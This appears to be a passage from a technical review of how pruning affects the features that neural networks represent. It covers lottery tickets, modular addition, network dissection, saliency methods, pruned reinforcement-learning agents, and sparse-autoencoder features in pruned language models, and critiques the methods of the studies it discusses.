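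A matrix C₀ first mixes the inputs together, standing in for the earlier layers of a deep network. The hidden layer's weights, W₁, act on this mixture and show no visible pattern. Multiplying the two matrices recovers the pattern:

C₁ = W₁C₀

Each row of C₁ shows how strongly one hidden neuron responds to each original input. After training, neurons whose output counts towards "yes" tend to have positive values on all four inputs of a clause, so they act as a soft AND. Neurons that count towards "no" tend to have one positive and three negative values, so they respond when one input is true and the other three are false. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes. One neuron can carry codes for several clauses, which is a simple case of superposition.

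Because W₁ acts on mixed inputs, deleting a weight can create a response as well as destroy one, even before retraining. Suppose C₀ turns two inputs, a and b, into a + b and a − b. A neuron that gives each output a weight of 1 computes (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a, so it ignores b. Without its second weight, it computes a + b, so the pruned neuron responds to a feature, b, that the dense neuron ignored.

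Bebchuk and Shavit followed one representative run through the ticket procedure. The dense network reached an accuracy of 0.978. When they kept only the largest 25% of its trained hidden-layer weights, many codes disappeared and accuracy fell to 0.725. When they applied the same mask to the initial random weights, new codes appeared and accuracy was 0.856. Retraining this sparse network raised accuracy to 0.963.

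The largest trained weights did worse than random values in the same positions, whereas a working core should have done better. They did worse because each code depended on a sum across the whole row and broke when most of the row was missing. Training had also tuned the neurons' thresholds to the full set of weights, so poor calibration may account for some of the fall. The rise with the initial weights is a supermask effect, and here the new codes are visible. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) reports a possibly related effect in an image classifier, where more neurons matched recognisable concepts after some weights were set to zero and the rest were rewound.

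A second experiment measured how much of the dense network's structure comes back. Bebchuk and Shavit trained networks with 32 hidden neurons and removed half of the hidden-layer weights, chosen by a curvature-based score related to Optimal Brain Damage. They compared the resulting ticket masks with random ones. The last column of the table gives the share of the dense network's codes that appeared on the same neuron in the sparse network. All figures are averages over five random seeds and three kinds of C₀.

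| Network | Accuracy | Codes | Dense codes on the same neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.771 | 105.5 | |
| Random mask, trained from initial weights | 0.736 | 97.8 | 20.0% |
| Ticket mask, trained from initial weights | 0.767 | 106.9 | 52.8% |
| Ticket mask, trained from weights at epoch 10 | 0.769 | 104.5 | 54.3% |
| Pruned with trained weights, no retraining | 0.761 | 112.1 | 62.6% |
| Pruned with trained weights, then retrained | 0.790 | 118.6 | 60.8% |

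The ticket masks brought back more than half of the dense network's codes on their original neurons, compared with a fifth for random masks. The rest were missing or had moved to other neurons, even though accuracy was almost the same as the dense network's.

The averages in the last two rows also imply that about 46 of the 112 codes present immediately after pruning were new, meaning they were absent from the same neurons in the dense network. After retraining, about 54 of 119 were new. Some of these may have been near misses in the dense network that pruning or retraining sharpened into full codes. Still, a list of the pruned network's codes would be a poor guide to where the dense network's codes were.

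Codes often move because neurons become crowded. In the representative run, one neuron would have carried four of the all-positive codes if every code had stayed where the mask first put it. Retraining moved one of them to a less crowded neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore also count a code as recovered if the same pattern for the same clause returns on any neuron. Recovery was consistently higher by this measure than when they counted only codes that returned on the same neuron. They conclude that a ticket preserves a family of codes but does not determine which neurons carry them.

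The higher figure is weaker evidence that the ticket preserved the codes. Each clause has only one all-positive code, and any network that solves the task with these codes needs most of them somewhere. The codes could therefore reappear because the task requires them, even if the mask carried nothing over from the dense network. The comparison with random masks on the same neurons is more convincing because the task does not determine where each code appears.

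The network's state just before retraining gives further evidence. Bebchuk and Shavit counted how many of the dense network's eventual codes were already in place or only one sign away. In the full set of initial weights, 59.4% were that close. The ticket mask raised the figure to 66.6%, while a random mask lowered it to 45.6%. The ticket mask thus moved the untrained network towards the dense network's final features, as Zhou and colleagues' account of masking would predict.

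The mask works best with the weights it came from. When Bebchuk and Shavit gave the sparse network new random weights, masks from dense training lost part of their advantage. In other tests, they chose which weights to keep by how close the neurons already were to a code. Some of these masks gave higher accuracy or more codes than masks chosen by initial weight size, even though they overlapped less with the mask from dense training. Different sets of connections can evidently support the same computation.

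*The feature-space alignment hypothesis for neural network sparsity* (Kong, Adler and Shavit, 2026) separates features from surviving weights more directly. In a similar setting, Kong, Adler and Shavit found that accuracy collapsed under standard pruning at about the point where C₁, the feature-space description of the network, diverged from the dense version. They then used an optimiser to choose sparse weights that preserved the dense network's feature structure, without requiring those weights to come from the original network. With the same amount of retraining, these networks recovered their performance on both logic and vision tasks at sparsities where standard pruning degraded it.

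So preserving the features can be enough even when the original weights are gone. This also weakens the idea that a network pruned to just before it fails contains only what the task needs. Standard pruning may fail because it damages features that other weights could still have represented at the same sparsity.

Bebchuk and Shavit still found codes in networks with up to 256 hidden neurons, but they do not claim that these particular codes exist in other kinds of network. The task in the larger networks was still made of clauses whose features they knew in advance. In a large model, researchers would first have to find the features, perhaps with sparse autoencoders.

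### Tickets for a known algorithm

Modular addition is a more natural test, because researchers have worked out an algorithm that some networks learn for it. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p, as on a clock face with p hours. Networks trained on it often show grokking, which means they memorise the training examples early and learn to answer new ones only much later.

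In 2023 Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned this task. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, using a few frequencies w, and combines the angles with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The algorithm then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. A network that uses this algorithm should have weights that vary periodically across the p numbers.

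Minegishi and colleagues made lottery tickets from networks that had learned addition modulo 67, usually removing 60% of the weights. Tickets taken before the dense network had fully generalised, at about epoch 25,000, never fully generalised. Later tickets did, and their test accuracy rose almost together with their training accuracy. Neither small weights nor sparsity explains this. A dense network with its weights scaled down to the same overall size as the tickets' generalised much later than they did. Sparse networks with random masks, or masks from SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow, did worse than the ordinary dense network.

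The tickets shortened the delay between memorising and generalising, although heavier pruning slowed memorisation. A ticket with 81% of its weights removed generalised even without weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights during training that earlier work had found necessary for grokking. Finding the mask had apparently already had the effect that weight decay has in the dense network.

At the rewind point, a ticket does not yet contain the algorithm, and its weights look random. Training still has to build the periodic solution, but the ticket helps it do so sooner. The ticket's weights are clearly periodic by epoch 2,000, while the dense network's still look random then and are periodic by epoch 30,000. The mask does hold some information about the solution, since its zeros follow the periodic pattern of the trained weights it came from. Masks from the other pruning methods show no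 such pattern.

Minegishi and colleagues also took a network that had only memorised its training examples, froze its weights and used edge-popup to search for a mask that would make it generalise. After 2,000 epochs, test accuracy had reached 92%. They conclude that finding a good subnetwork is enough for generalisation.

The word "discovering" is open to doubt. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric algorithm grows smoothly during training, so the memorising network may already have contained part of it, hidden by the memorised answers. Or the search may have built a solution from whatever weights were available, as Zhou and colleagues' searches did with random weights. Running edge-popup on an untrained network of the same design would help distinguish these explanations.

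The evidence that the tickets use the known trigonometric algorithm is also indirect. Minegishi and colleagues inferred it from the periodicity of the weights, which they measured by how far each neuron's weights concentrate on a few frequencies. Their plots of periodic weights come from a simpler network without attention, whereas Nanda and colleagues identified the algorithm in a transformer. Later work that Minegishi and colleagues cite found that networks can learn more complicated algorithms for modular addition. A more direct test would be to remove the frequencies on which a trained ticket's weights concentrate and see whether it can still add.

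## What heavily pruned image and game-playing networks still represent

Bebchuk and Shavit could read their networks' features directly because they had designed the task. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a network that classifies photographs, so researchers first have to decide how to recognise one. Abbasi-Asl and Yu sorted AlexNet's filters by eye. Adamczewski and Park looked at the outputs of first-layer channels that their method ranked as important. They saw parts of handwritten digits and the overall shapes of clothes, and suggested that compressed networks still perform well because they contain "the core class-distinguishing features". The pictures alone can't establish that explanation, because the deleted channels may have produced similar ones. Frankle and Bau made the first direct test with an automatic measure, which let them follow the same units as the network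 shrank.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Frankle and Bau used network dissection, a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had introduced. It relies on Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled regions with about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, and marks the pixels where it does so. If M is the set of marked pixels and L is the set that people labelled with a concept, the unit's score for that concept is

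IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score is the area the two sets share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas totalled over many images. A unit that marked every dog pixel and nothing else would score 1 for "dog".

Frankle and Bau counted a unit as interpretable if it scored above 0.05 for some concept, which is a low bar. If the unit's region and the concept's region were the same size, a score of 0.05 would mean that less than a tenth of each lay inside the other. *Network Dissection* had used 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that *Network Dissection* gave no reason for this threshold and that even its best illustrated matches score only about 0.30. Scores are low partly because each unit marks so few pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the image area and a unit marks 0.5%, all of it within the concept's region, the score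 is only 0.10.

The automatic labels are better than their scores suggest, at least in late layers. Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most strongly activated each unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, reports that changing the threshold affects how many units pass but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

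A more serious limitation is that the method only finds concepts that single units represent. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The method then found 80% fewer concepts, although the layer held the same information and the next layer could have undone the rotation. A lower count after pruning could therefore mean that the network still represents the same concepts, but across several units.

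### ResNet-50 as it loses its weights

Frankle and Bau applied this measure to 2,048 units in the last group of layers in ResNet-50. They pruned, reset and retrained the network from three different random starts. In all three trials, the number of interpretable units and the number of distinct concepts held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained. Both then began to decline gradually, at about the same point as accuracy. In the one trial they broke down by type of concept, objects and scenes fluctuated more than simpler concepts such as colours, and were more likely to disappear under extreme pruning.

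Pruning did not make the network more interpretable at any stage. This is evidence against the idea that surplus weights obscure a simpler function, at least if removing them should make individual units easier to interpret. It is also evidence against the opposite worry, that pruning crowds more concepts into each remaining unit, because the number of interpretable units would then have fallen well before accuracy did.

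However, a steady concept count is weak evidence that the *same* features survived. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet from several random starts and found similar numbers of concepts each time. A pruned network could therefore match its parent's count even after learning largely new features.

Frankle and Bau therefore also compared individual units. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable in the dense network still were, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. This means roughly 56% of the original interpretable units kept their concept, 24% matched a different one, and 20% no longer matched any. Accuracy at this sparsity had dropped by about one percentage point.

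With so many concepts to choose from, 70% agreement is unlikely to be luck. But the paper doesn't report how often two *unpruned* networks would agree if both were retrained from the same early weights. They would probably disagree on some units, because a unit whose score slips from 0.051 to 0.049 counts as lost, and one that matches "cat" and "dog" about equally well can switch labels after a tiny change. If the unpruned networks agreed on 60% of units, pruning would have changed almost nothing, but if they agreed on 95%, it would have changed the roles of about two units in five. This comparison would also show how much of the agreement comes from the shared early weights, which may already incline a unit towards a particular concept.

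The experiment covers only one way of pruning. Frankle and Bau removed individual weights, so all 2,048 units remained to be counted. Removing whole filters would leave fewer units, and that alone can affect the result. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and made some other changes to the design, they found many more concepts at nearly the same accuracy. Frankle and Bau also suggest that ordinary fine-tuning, which keeps the trained weights, might preserve more of the dense network's representations than resetting the weights does.

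*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that network dissection also does not test whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept matched to that unit.

### Saliency maps and extracted concepts

Later studies examined which parts of an image influence the network's decisions. A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the prediction. The simplest kind, Vanilla Gradients, uses the slope of the prediction with respect to each pixel. Integrated Gradients averages these slopes as the input gradually changes from a blank picture to the original image.

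Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, used the lottery-ticket procedure to prune a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Accuracy was 84.2% in the dense network, peaked at 85.6% with 30% of the weights removed, and was still 84.0% with 70% removed. Light pruning concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels. The maps were sharpest at about 10% pruning for Vanilla Gradients and 20% for Integrated Gradients.

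Suwal and colleagues also tested whether the maps were faithful. They removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly accuracy fell, since deleting the pixels the network uses should lower accuracy most. Vanilla Gradients did best at 20% pruning. Integrated Gradients hardly changed up to that point and did best at 50% to 70%. The level of pruning that makes a network easiest to explain therefore depends on the explanation method.

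When Suwal and colleagues extracted concepts from the same networks, they got a different result. They used CRAFT, which cuts images into patches, breaks the network's activations on these patches into a set number of recurring patterns, and estimates how much each pattern affects the prediction. For the category "parachute", the unpruned network's main patterns were brightly coloured canopies against clear sky. From 30% pruning onwards, parachute parts increasingly shared a pattern with water, folds of fabric or unrelated textures. At 70%, the top pattern still contained parachutes, but most of the other nine were mixed or irrelevant.

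Accuracy had barely changed and the Integrated Gradients maps were at their most faithful, but the concepts had become harder to recognise. These findings are compatible because a faithful map correctly identifies the pixels a network uses, even if the network uses them in a way that makes little sense to people. The evidence for merging is weak, though. Suwal and colleagues judged the patterns by eye, for one category, and some of the differences may arise because CRAFT fits a new set of ten patterns to each network.

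Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, tracked named concepts in a ResNet that identifies bird species as they pruned 10% of its remaining weights per round. At each stage, they trained a simple classifier to predict the species from concepts read out of the network, such as "grey breast" or "cone-shaped bill", and listed the three concepts with the largest weights for each species. In their results for ten species, 19 of the dense network's 30 top concepts were still in the top three for their species after the first round. That number fell to 12 with 72.9% of the network's weights left, and to 6 with 23% left.

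Ghosh and Batmanghelich conclude that drastic pruning alters the representation and that this may explain the loss of performance. But the bird network's accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48% by the time 28% of its weights remained, so the later lists of top concepts describe a badly damaged network. The first round is more informative, because over a third of the top concepts changed after pruning only 10% of the weights, which suggests that the ranking is unstable. Many of the concepts, such as a grey breast and a grey belly, tend to occur together, and a small change in training could change which one ranks higher. Retraining a dense network for one more round would have shown how much of the turnover was unrelated to pruning.

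In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025), Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the type of network by measuring how much of each saliency map fell inside the outline of the labelled object. They looked for "sweet spots", sparsities at which both this score and accuracy improved. ResNet-18 had one at 15% sparsity and ResNet-50 at 25.8%. Of the two image transformers, Swin had a partial one at 50%, where one of the scores got worse, and ViT-B-32 had none. Under heavier pruning, accuracy fell in all four networks. The ResNets' saliency scores held steady or rose, while most of the transformers' scores fell.

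The argument about core features concerns much higher sparsities than any of these sweet spots. A search over many sparsities and several scores will also find a few joint improvements by chance, so the exact percentages need to be checked with other training runs. A saliency map can also stay on the object while the network changes which of the object's features it uses. In one of Cassano and colleagues' examples, ResNet-50 mistook a tench, a freshwater fish, for a sturgeon before pruning, then for a chameleon and finally for a Komodo dragon as it was pruned. The maps increasingly highlighted the texture of the scales and a net pattern. Scales lie inside the fish's outline, so highlighting them would be scored as correct even if the network had stopped using the fish's shape.

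von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, went back to single units, this time in GoogLeNet, another image classifier. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Score estimates how easily someone who had seen images that strongly and weakly activate a unit could tell which new images would activate it. Across networks pruned in several ways, the correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, which they describe as no significant relationship.

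This result is weak evidence about whether features survive, because networks with an accuracy of about 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories, could still score highly. Von Rad and Seuffert explain that a network that mainly distinguished colours could have predictable units and still classify almost nothing correctly. The score depends on whether each unit responds to images that resemble one another, so a unit could lose its original feature, acquire another and keep the same score.

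### Neurons that pruning switches on

Retraining could have created the differences in all of these studies except some of the GoogLeNet tests. But pruning can create new responses even without retraining, as in Bebchuk and Shavit's networks. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues examined methods that search for the smallest group of neurons that preserves a network's response to one image. Earlier work had treated such groups as the critical path through the network.

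Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +1 from one neuron and −2 from another. The total is negative, so it outputs zero. Deleting the neuron that sends −2 raises the total to +1, so the ReLU neuron now outputs 1. The smaller network may then need this neuron to reproduce the original network's output, even though the neuron output zero when the full network produced that result.

Khakzar and colleagues looked for neurons that were inactive in the original network but kept after pruning. They tested VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons for each image. They built one pruning method to seek out inactive neurons while preserving the network's response, and about 69% of the neurons it kept had been inactive in the original network. Even for the pruning method with the lowest share, the figure was about 8%. The 69% figure shows what the pruning objective allows, not what usually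 happens. Ordinary pruning also has to find one mask that works for all images, so neither percentage carries over to it directly. But both show that a neuron can be necessary in the pruned network even if it played no active role in the original network's response.

### Inputs that pruning removes

The most favourable evidence comes from which inputs pruned networks stop using. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) pruned agents that had learned to play games and control simulated bodies through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. They used the lottery-ticket procedure, rewinding the remaining weights to their starting values. If pruning removes every connection from an input to the first layer, the agent can no longer use that input.

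One agent moved through a maze, collecting coins and avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. It saw the maze as six 10-by-20 maps, one for each type of object, which gave it 1,200 on-or-off inputs. In the enemy map, every input that pruning removed represented a place no enemy could reach. This is an easy case for pruning because those inputs are always zero, so training never adjusts the weights attached to them and the weights tend to stay small.

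The results from simplified Atari-style games are more impressive because the removed inputs did vary. In *Space Invaders*, pruning removed all information about enemy bullets more than one step away, since the agent needs information only about bullets that are about to hit it. In *Freeway*, where the agent crosses a road, pruning left only those positions of the slowest car that the agent needed in order to react in time. In *Breakout*, it removed the bottom row of the map of the ball's position, where the game is already over once the ball arrives.

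Pruning also reduced the inputs that agents used in physical control tasks. The pruned agent that balanced a pole on a moving cart kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity, and lost the cart's position and velocity. The one that swung up a two-link pendulum kept the two angular velocities and lost all information about the angles. A simulated walker could reach full performance with 11 of its 22 inputs, while a four-legged "ant" needed 22 of 28.

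Vischer and colleagues then trained new, dense networks on only the inputs that had survived pruning, a check that is rarely possible for hidden features. In the maze, such a network learned as quickly as one with all 1,200 inputs. Agents also learned the pole and pendulum tasks from two inputs per task. The surviving inputs are therefore sufficient for learning these tasks, even without the pruned network or its mask.

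However, this conclusion is about the task. The dense pendulum agent may well have used the angles even though another agent can manage without them, just as Mozer and Smolensky's network used nearly all the features of its trains. One could test this by scrambling the angles while the dense agent acts and checking whether its actions change.

The method also needed some tuning. Vischer and colleagues ranked weights from all layers together, so layers that started with smaller weights tended to lose more of them. Layers with more inputs usually start with smaller weights. The maze agent's input layer had many inputs and lost many weights, while the control agents' input layers had few inputs and started with large weights. Pruning reliably found the minimal inputs for the pole and pendulum once the researchers made the input layer's starting weights ten times smaller, but it removed too much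 when they made them smaller still. Without the retraining check, it would have been hard to know which setting was right.

The size of network an agent needs can also depend on how it learns. Vischer and colleagues could prune agents further before performance fell when the agents were trained to imitate an expert instead of exploring for themselves. The smallest network that pruning can reach therefore depends on what it takes to learn the final behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

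In agents with fully connected layers, shuffling the surviving starting weights did little harm, but shuffling the mask as well greatly reduced how far the agents could be pruned. Starting weights often mattered more in lottery tickets for image classifiers. This difference makes sense if the mask mainly helps by hiding irrelevant inputs. In some games, starting weights mattered more for convolutional agents, perhaps because a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position and so can't ignore a particular one.

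Other studies found similar selectivity. *Neural Network Pruning by Gradient Descent* (2023) used artificial data in which some inputs were unrelated to any label, and the connections left after pruning showed which inputs mattered. *Pruning deep neural networks generates a sparse, bio-inspired nonlinear controller* (2022) examined 858 networks that control a model of insect flight, each with 93% of its weights removed. All 858 had lost every connection from the same input, the initial angular velocity of the head and thorax. This suggests that the input is redundant for the task, and the paper interprets the result the same way.

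No one knows in advance which pixels matter in a photograph, but their arrangement gives some indication. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, pruned a fully connected network trained on 1.3 million small ImageNet pictures. The first-layer neurons again kept mostly local connections, and those with the most connections often responded to edges or patches of colour, much like the filters of a convolutional network. Removing the most connected neurons from the pruned network lowered accuracy much faster than removing the least connected ones.

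Pellegrini and Biroli also showed that pruning produced local features only when the network could learn something general about the task. When they trained on a small fraction of the pictures, the surviving connections looked random. The same happened when they grouped the 1,000 categories into ten arbitrary classes instead of ten meaningful ones such as "dog" and "device", even though the pictures were the same.

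These features are relevant to the task, but they may not be the same ones the dense network used. Accuracy rose from under 9% to over 12% as pruning removed 99% of the weights, so pruning and retraining must have improved the solution as well as reducing it.

Relevance is easier to check in the inputs than in hidden layers because an input's meaning does not depend on the network. The cart's velocity is the same quantity in every agent, before and after pruning, and an experimenter can delete it from the data and train again. If the experimenter deletes a hidden unit instead, the retrained network may learn the same feature in another unit or spread it over several. Vischer and colleagues say that it is hard to assess whether masks in the later layers also remove irrelevant information.

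## Whether pruning keeps common or rare features

Pruning mostly removed inputs that Vischer and colleagues' agents never needed during play. Features inside a large network are harder to sort into needed and unneeded, because a feature can be decisive on a few examples and irrelevant on all the others. A network could lose hundreds of such features with little effect on its average accuracy. If pruning keeps mainly the common features, the pruned network is a poor guide to how the dense one handles unusual examples.

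Pruned image classifiers do worst on atypical pictures, which suggests that pruning removes rare features first. In pruned language models, however, the rarest SAE features appear to survive best.

### Images on which pruned classifiers change their answers

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks from different random weights at each level of sparsity, to compare groups of networks rather than single ones. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, another ResNet on CIFAR-10, and a third on CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colours in photographs of celebrities. They removed weights gradually during training by magnitude pruning, and weights already set to zero kept receiving updates.

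For each test image, Hooker and colleagues compared the label that the 30 dense networks predicted most often with the label that the 30 pruned networks predicted most often. If the two differed, they called the image a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE. The definition ignores the correct answer, so a PIE can also be an image on which pruning fixed a mistake. They also tested whether each category's accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall average. The table gives their results for ImageNet, including networks in which they rounded the weights after training but removed none.

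| Compression | Accuracy | Categories significantly affected | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy was only four percentage points lower, but the usual answer changed on more than 10% of the test images. The losses were also concentrated, and among the categories that changed significantly, the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

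Rounding to 16 bits barely alters a network, yet it produced about 2,000 PIEs, so its row in the table is a useful baseline for the others. Most of these PIEs probably come from comparing two separately trained groups of networks. When 30 networks split almost evenly between two labels, the most common label among another 30 can easily be the other one. The 58 affected categories are close to the 50 that a test at the 5% level would flag by chance among 1,000. The figures for 30% pruning therefore show little effect beyond ordinary variation between training runs, while those for 70% and 90% show a clear one.

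The same variation complicates the evidence about which images pruning affects most. Dense networks correctly classified only 39.8% of the PIEs found at 90% sparsity, against 81.2% of the other images. But the definition of a PIE favours images on which networks already disagree, and this lowers accuracy because networks that disagree can't all be right. Accuracy was even lower, at 26.2%, on the PIEs found at 30% sparsity. That makes sense if light pruning mainly changes the answers on images that were near-ties, while heavy pruning also changes them on easier images.

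To find out what PIEs look like, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet images without telling them which were PIEs. The participants judged that 43.6% of PIEs required a fine distinction between similar categories, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of other images. They found several objects in 59.2% of PIEs and 39.5% of other images, and a wrong or inadequate label on 20.1% of PIEs and 8.9% of other images. Blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures were about equally common in both groups.

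These are mostly signs of ambiguity rather than rarity. A photograph of a canoe and a paddle is hard to label even if the training set contains thousands like it. Images on which two groups of *dense* networks disagree would have been a better comparison group, since they would be ambiguous too. Hooker and colleagues also report that uncommon attributes are over-represented among PIEs, which is more direct evidence about rarity.

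Their tests on distorted images don't depend on how they selected PIEs. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell in relative terms by about 5% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 8% on pictures with altered brightness, and 40% (from 42.2% to 25.3%) on pictures with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The pruned networks had lost much more of their ability to handle these unfamiliar images than the drop in ordinary test accuracy suggests.

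Hooker and colleagues infer that dense networks use most of their capacity for uncommon examples. The experiments don't measure how capacity is divided, but they are evidence against treating the removed weights as redundant, since at least some of them helped with images that contribute little to average accuracy.

"Forget" is a loose description, though. The pruned networks were sparse for much of their training, so they may never have learned what the dense networks learned about these images. The study also measures only predictions, so it can't show whether a network lost a feature or kept it but stopped using it correctly.

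### Rare features that appear to survive

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) examined the features directly. They pruned three small language models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, to sparsities of up to 60% without retraining. They used magnitude pruning and Wanda, which also accounts for the signal entering each weight. They then trained new SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the dense and pruned versions of each model.

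A feature from the dense model's dictionary counted as surviving if it and some feature from the pruned model's dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 if two features' directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

Borobia and colleagues sorted the dense model's features into fifths by firing rate, the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) on which a feature is active. In 11 of 17 comparisons, the share of features that survived fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. The table lists some of their results with each pruned model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A perplexity of 300 is equivalent to choosing among 300 equally likely tokens. The dense models' perplexities were 64.2 (Gemma 3), 410 (Gemma 2) and 17.7 (Llama).

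| Model and pruning | Perplexity | Survival, rarest fifth | Survival, most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude, 30% | 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 30% | 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 50% | 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, magnitude, 30% | 2,359 | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2, Wanda, 30% | 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama, magnitude, 50% | 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |
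| Llama, Wanda, 50% | 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features carry generic information and share their weights with many other features, so almost any cut damages them. They think rare features depend on more specific combinations of weights, which pruning is less likely to disturb. If they are right, pruning acts as a kind of feature selection that keeps specialised information.

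The perplexities make that account hard to accept as it stands, because the feature matches in Gemma 3 don't measure how well the model still works. After Wanda removed half its weights, Gemma 3 could hardly predict text, yet 65.2% of its rarest features counted as survivors. At 30% sparsity, Wanda left the model with a much worse perplexity than magnitude pruning did (822 against 333) but kept more features overall (66.9% against 52.1%). The same happened at 20% and 40%, although the paper states that Wanda consistently outperforms magnitude pruning.

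### Dictionaries that start alike

An SAE starts training from random directions set by a number called the seed. Borobia and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on the *same* model with different seeds, and only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched.

This is a serious problem for the survival figures. Two SAEs trained on one dense model describe the same activations, so they should match at least as well as SAEs trained on a dense model and its pruned version. For dense Gemma 3, the match between SAEs trained with different seeds was 2.7%. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights, the match between the dense and pruned models' SAEs was 52.1%. Pruning cannot explain the higher match, so the SAEs in the second comparison must have had something in common besides similar activations.

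The most likely candidate is the seed. The paper's comparisons between conditions use seed 0 "as the reference", which seems to mean that the dense and pruned dictionaries both started from seed 0. If so, every feature in one dictionary was initially identical to a feature in the other, so the match was 100% before training, and training then made the paired features diverge.

Training would have pulled frequent features further apart than rare ones. These SAEs reconstruct each activation from only the 64 strongest features, and training adjusts only those features. A frequent feature is therefore updated constantly, while a rare one stays close to where it started. Rare features would match best even if their directions reflected nothing about the model.

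The training set-up makes this more plausible. The SAEs were trained repeatedly on the same 1.5 million tokens of text, so they would have had only about 15 distinct examples from which to learn a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens. By comparison, the research group EleutherAI used 8 billion tokens when it compared SAEs with different seeds on the language model Pythia-160m.

Borobia and colleagues treat the low match between dictionaries with different seeds as the level expected by chance, and argue that matches 18 to 29 times higher must reflect a real effect of pruning. But dictionaries with different seeds start with different directions. The proper baseline for two dictionaries with the same seed is another pair with the same seed, both trained on the dense model but on different text. If the rare features in that pair also matched best, pruning would not explain the pattern.

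Two other checks would take little work. Comparing every trained feature with its own starting direction would show directly whether the rare ones had moved. The second check is to match dense and pruned dictionaries trained from different seeds. Few features would match, but if the rare ones still matched best, shared starting points could not be the reason.

The strength of the effect is uncertain because training periodically restarted features that had stopped firing. Depending on how the restarts worked, they could have separated twins or made them alike again. The shared seed also means that the matches can't be used to distinguish a rare feature that survived from one that the SAE never properly learned, but it doesn't prove that pruning destroyed the rare features.

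### What the ablation measured

Even if the matches were sound, they would show only that a direction is still present. To see whether surviving features matter more, Borobia and colleagues removed the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities for the next token. In dense Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the surviving features and 0.696 for the lost ones. In all three models, dense and pruned, the two groups differed by at most 1.2%. Borobia and colleagues conclude that survival does not predict causal importance.

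The conclusion may be right, but this test could hardly have found anything else. To remove a feature, they passed the activation **x** through the SAE, set the strength f of that feature to zero, and put the SAE's output back into the model in place of **x**. They then compared the result with the output of the original, untouched model. If **x̂** is the SAE's full reconstruction and **d** is the feature's direction, the total change to the activation is

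**x** − (**x̂** − f**d**) = (**x** − **x̂**) + f**d**

The term f**d** is the feature's own contribution, and **x** − **x̂** is everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. This reconstruction error is the same whichever feature is removed. It was large for dense Gemma 3, where the SAEs left 36.7% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The feature's own contribution is usually zero, because an average feature in this dictionary of 9,216 features fires on only 0.7% of tokens.

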